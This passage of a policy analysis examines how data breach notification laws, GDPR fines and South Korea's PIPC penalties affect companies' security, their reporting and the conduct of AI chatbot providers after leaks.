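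In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) found that the effect of these laws on identity theft reports depends on what they require. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states whose reports had followed a similar path before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
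|---|---|
| Companies must tell the state regulator | About 10 per cent fewer |
| The law covers encrypted data too | About 10 per cent fewer |
| Basic duty to tell people, or a right for them to sue | About 3 to 5 per cent fewer |
| Companies must disclose even leaks they consider low-risk | About 5 per cent more |

South Korea's rules differ from the pattern these results support, because companies must tell people even about leaks too minor to report to the PIPC. The European rules, which give priority to notifying the regulator, are closer to that pattern. The 5 per cent rise may partly reflect better detection, because people who receive a notice may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

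### Effects on companies and their customers

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured companies' precautions directly by recording which version of web server software 213,810 firms used. He compared firms based in California with firms elsewhere, before and after California's disclosure law. Hackers exploit known flaws in outdated software, and he found that firms running older versions were more likely to suffer a leak. The law made Californian firms' software 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer, a gain of about ten days by one of his estimates.

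Companies may also fear losing customers after a leak, but the evidence that customers leave is weak. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, an American hardware chain from which hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They used one bank's debit card records for 302 stores over 20 weeks. Because customers can leave more easily when there is another shop nearby, they compared the 188 stores that were within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with the 114 that were not. They found no difference between the two groups in sales or visits after the news broke.

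Given the margin of error, sales could have fallen by as much as about 16 per cent, but the figures for visits make a fall of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The leak was still expensive. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, cite an estimate that Home Depot spent 300 million dollars on steps that helped keep its customers.

They also found a sign that deadlines affect behaviour. On average, American companies took as long to notify people as the law allowed, which was 45 days in many states. A company that uses all the time allowed will notify people sooner if the deadline is 72 hours.

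None of these studies measures the effect on AI companies, and identity theft is a poor measure of the harm from a leaked conversation. If an employer reads an employee's leaked chats about depression, the harm will not appear in the FTC's identity theft figures. Customers could put more pressure on chatbot companies than on social networks, because a user can switch chatbots without persuading friends to move too, but nobody appears to have tested this.

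### The effect of European fines

European regulators had imposed about 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines by January 2026, including about 4 billion from Ireland's regulator, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The largest fines concerned transfers of data abroad and consent for advertising, not poor security, so the total is weak evidence that Europe punishes leaks heavily.

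A fine can cost a company more than the sum it pays. *GDPR* (2024), a study of workers' views of the law, cites research by Ford and colleagues that found companies' shares were about 1 per cent lower three days after a fine than expected from the wider market. For a company worth 50 billion euros, that is a loss of 500 million in market value, far more than most fines. Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts, and it doesn't apply to companies without publicly traded shares.

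Another study looked at the public's response. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) estimates that website traffic from EU users fell by a further 5.1 per cent, relative to other users, after one widely reported French fine. The researchers, who followed websites for 83 weeks, warn that the fall may have continued an earlier trend. A fall in traffic also does not show that companies handled data better.

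Courts can undo a fine years later. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine of 746 million euros because the regulator had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. The court confirmed the violations and sent the case back. Six days later, a court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine of 15 million euros. A company that expects years of litigation may treat a large fine as a distant risk.

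Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues believe the GDPR has pushed companies towards better security, but concede that the effect of its notification rules is hard to separate from that of the law as a whole.

### What AI providers changed

Without statistical studies of AI companies, the best evidence is the order of events in individual cases. The evidence that a regulator influenced a company is strongest when the regulator asked for a specific change and the company then made it.

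| Change | What came before | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI let users and non-users object to training, April 2023 | Italy made this a condition for lifting its ban | Strong |
| DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano, April 2025 | The PIPC was inspecting the company and questioned the transfers | Strong |
| DeepSeek let users opt out of training, March 2025 | The same inspection, while European regulators were also investigating | Fairly strong |
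| OpenAI removed the option that let search engines list shared chats, July 2025 | Press reports | Strong, but no regulator had acted |
| OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, November 2025 | The breach at Mixpanel | Strong, but no regulator had acted |
| Anthropic promised closer monitoring of outside software, November 2026 | Cathedral's intrusion | Clear, but so far only a promise |

On 2 September 2026, Anthropic also announced new safeguards for business customers that combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). These safeguards cannot be a response to the leak of Claude business accounts, because Cathedral did not enter Anthropic's systems until October.

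Publicity sometimes works faster than regulators. OpenAI withdrew its search option within days of the first reports, while DeepSeek kept sending prompts to Volcano for more than two months after the PIPC's first questions. But journalists notice what users can see, such as a chat in Google's search results, and they could not easily have discovered where DeepSeek's servers were sending prompts.

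Providers sometimes change their documents without changing their practices. OpenAI now publishes a privacy policy for South Korea, after the PIPC criticised its English-only policy in 2023. In 2026, however, the PIPC found that emails to the address given by OpenAI's domestic agent went unanswered, a problem that checking the policy alone would not have revealed.

Providers have also expanded their use of customer data. In 2025, after several years of enforcement against AI companies, Anthropic began training on the chats of consumers who allowed it. It told consumers about the change and gave them a choice, which is the kind of conduct regulators had asked for. Enforcement may have shaped how Anthropic made the change without discouraging it from using more data.

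The effect on other companies seems weaker. The PIPC fined OpenAI for a late report in 2023. Two years later, OpenAI published its notice about Mixpanel a day after receiving the stolen records, which may reflect that experience. Anthropic could have learned from the same fine, but took 21 days to report its own leak. These are only two cases, and the facts of the leaks differed.

### Small fines as a cost of business

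A company may treat a small fine as the price of continuing to break the rules. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the scholar Julia Black: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option." It also cites a warning from environmental law that a fine set too low can teach a polluter that polluting is profitable.

The objection is convincing for companies that knowingly break the rules. The matchmaking company Duo paid 1.2 billion won, or about 2,800 won per affected member, after leaking details such as the religion and marital history of more than 427,000 members. But some companies break the rules because they do not know them, as DeepSeek partly did when it launched in South Korea. For these companies, an explanation may be enough.

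A published ruling can also cost a company customers. Anthropic has thousands of customers that each spend more in a year than its maximum fine for a late report and a late notice, so losing one of them would cost it more than the fine. Even if the fine is trivial, an AI company that sells to large businesses therefore has more reason to care about a published ruling than one with a free app and no business customers.

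### Large fines and silence

Korean companies make the opposite complaint about the new ceiling. 김 (2026), in *[ANDA 칼럼] 개인정보 과징금 10%에 해킹까지 기업은 '사면초가'*, quotes a company official who feared that businesses would go under. Jung Yeon-sung, a business professor at Dankook University, thought Coupang's surcharge somewhat excessive and expected the company to invest less, since the surcharge was close to its American parent's operating income for the previous year. Leaks also depend partly on luck, so a careful company may suffer one while a careless company escapes attack. PIPA's exemption for companies that took every required measure partly addresses this concern.

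A more serious worry is that large penalties encourage companies to hide leaks. Suppose a company expects a surcharge of 10 billion won if it reports a leak. If it hides the leak and the PIPC finds out, the 30 per cent increase could raise the surcharge to 13 billion. Counting only the surcharge, hiding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 77 per cent (10 divided by 13). Raising the ceiling does not change this percentage, but it increases the amount a company can save by hiding.

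Rewards for openness help more. BigGo ファイナンス's *韓国、個人情報流出を繰り返せば売上高の10%を課徴金に…11日から強化版保護法を施行* (2026) lists a quick response among the grounds for a reduction of up to 40 per cent, although other accounts mention only investment in protection. A company that reported promptly and received the full reduction would pay 6 billion won, and hiding the leak would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 46 per cent. A hidden leak may also come to light if criminals offer the data for sale or an employee reports it.

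Reports to the PIPC have risen steeply since 2022, even though an amendment raised the surcharges in 2023. This suggests that higher penalties have not generally deterred companies from reporting leaks. Some companies may still not report them, since attacks may have increased faster than reports.

### Who benefits from the money

*A ‘10% hacking fine’ that benefits only the government* (Kim, 2026) reports the criticism that surcharges do nothing for the victims. According to *개인정보 유출땐 큰 일"...과징금 10% 시대* (김, 2026), Korea University professor Kwon Hun-yeong prefers that courts punish leaks through damages. He argues that government intervention has become excessive and that larger surcharges do not bring victims larger payments.

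Coupang's case supports part of this argument. On 11 September 2026, the day the new ceiling took effect, the company rejected a mediator's proposal that it pay 100,000 won to each victim in a dispute brought by 50 consumers. Paying the same amount to all 37.5 million people affected would have cost about 3.75 trillion won, six times its record surcharge. Compensation that large would deter companies more than any penalty the PIPC has imposed.

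But few victims sue, and those who do may wait years. The users who sued Scatter Lab over Iruda waited more than four years for a judgment, which the company then appealed. According to Asia Business Daily, a bill introduced in February 2026 aims to make compensation more effective, because people struggle to prove negligence when a company insists it took due care. Until claims become easier, damages alone would leave most leaks unpunished. Regulatory action can also support lawsuits, since victims can use the PIPC's findings in court.

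### Notices that people ignore

The legal scholar Fred Cate raised the same worry as BSA, that people learn to ignore warnings, in 2005. He later argued that if leaks cause real harm, a notice does too little because it leaves the victim to deal with the harm, and if they do not, the notice is a needless expense. Kesari's result for low-risk leaks gives this argument some support.

How useful a notice is depends on what leaked. A developer told that an API key has leaked can cancel it within minutes. Someone whose conversation about an illness has leaked cannot change the illness, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues make the same point about medical records. But the notice still lets that person seek compensation, watch for blackmail and decide what to tell the chatbot in future.

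Other organisations can also act on a warning. A bank that knows which customers' details have leaked can look out for unusual payments, and a regulator can warn other companies that use the same faulty software. These benefits remain even if most people delete the notice unread, which is a reason to send individuals fewer trivial notices while keeping reports to regulators.

### National rules for a global service

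A chatbot company runs much the same service everywhere but has to follow different laws. Some differences, such as notification deadlines, are easy to handle, because a provider that notifies everyone within 72 hours meets South Korea's deadline and will usually meet those of American states, which are often 30 to 60 days. Anthropic notified its Korean and foreign business customers on the same day.

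Conflicts between countries' laws are harder for providers to handle. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, while European law gives people the right to have their data erased. A company can't satisfy both for the same chat unless one of the laws makes an exception. Smaller providers also pay for legal advice in each country, and some may decide not to launch in certain countries.

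One advantage of separate laws is that researchers can compare their effects. Kesari could measure the effect of notifying regulators of leaks only because some American states required it and others did not. He warns that a federal law could block further experiments by the states if it merely copied the basic duties they already share. A common reporting form would spare companies much of the duplicated work while leaving each country free to decide which leaks to penalise.
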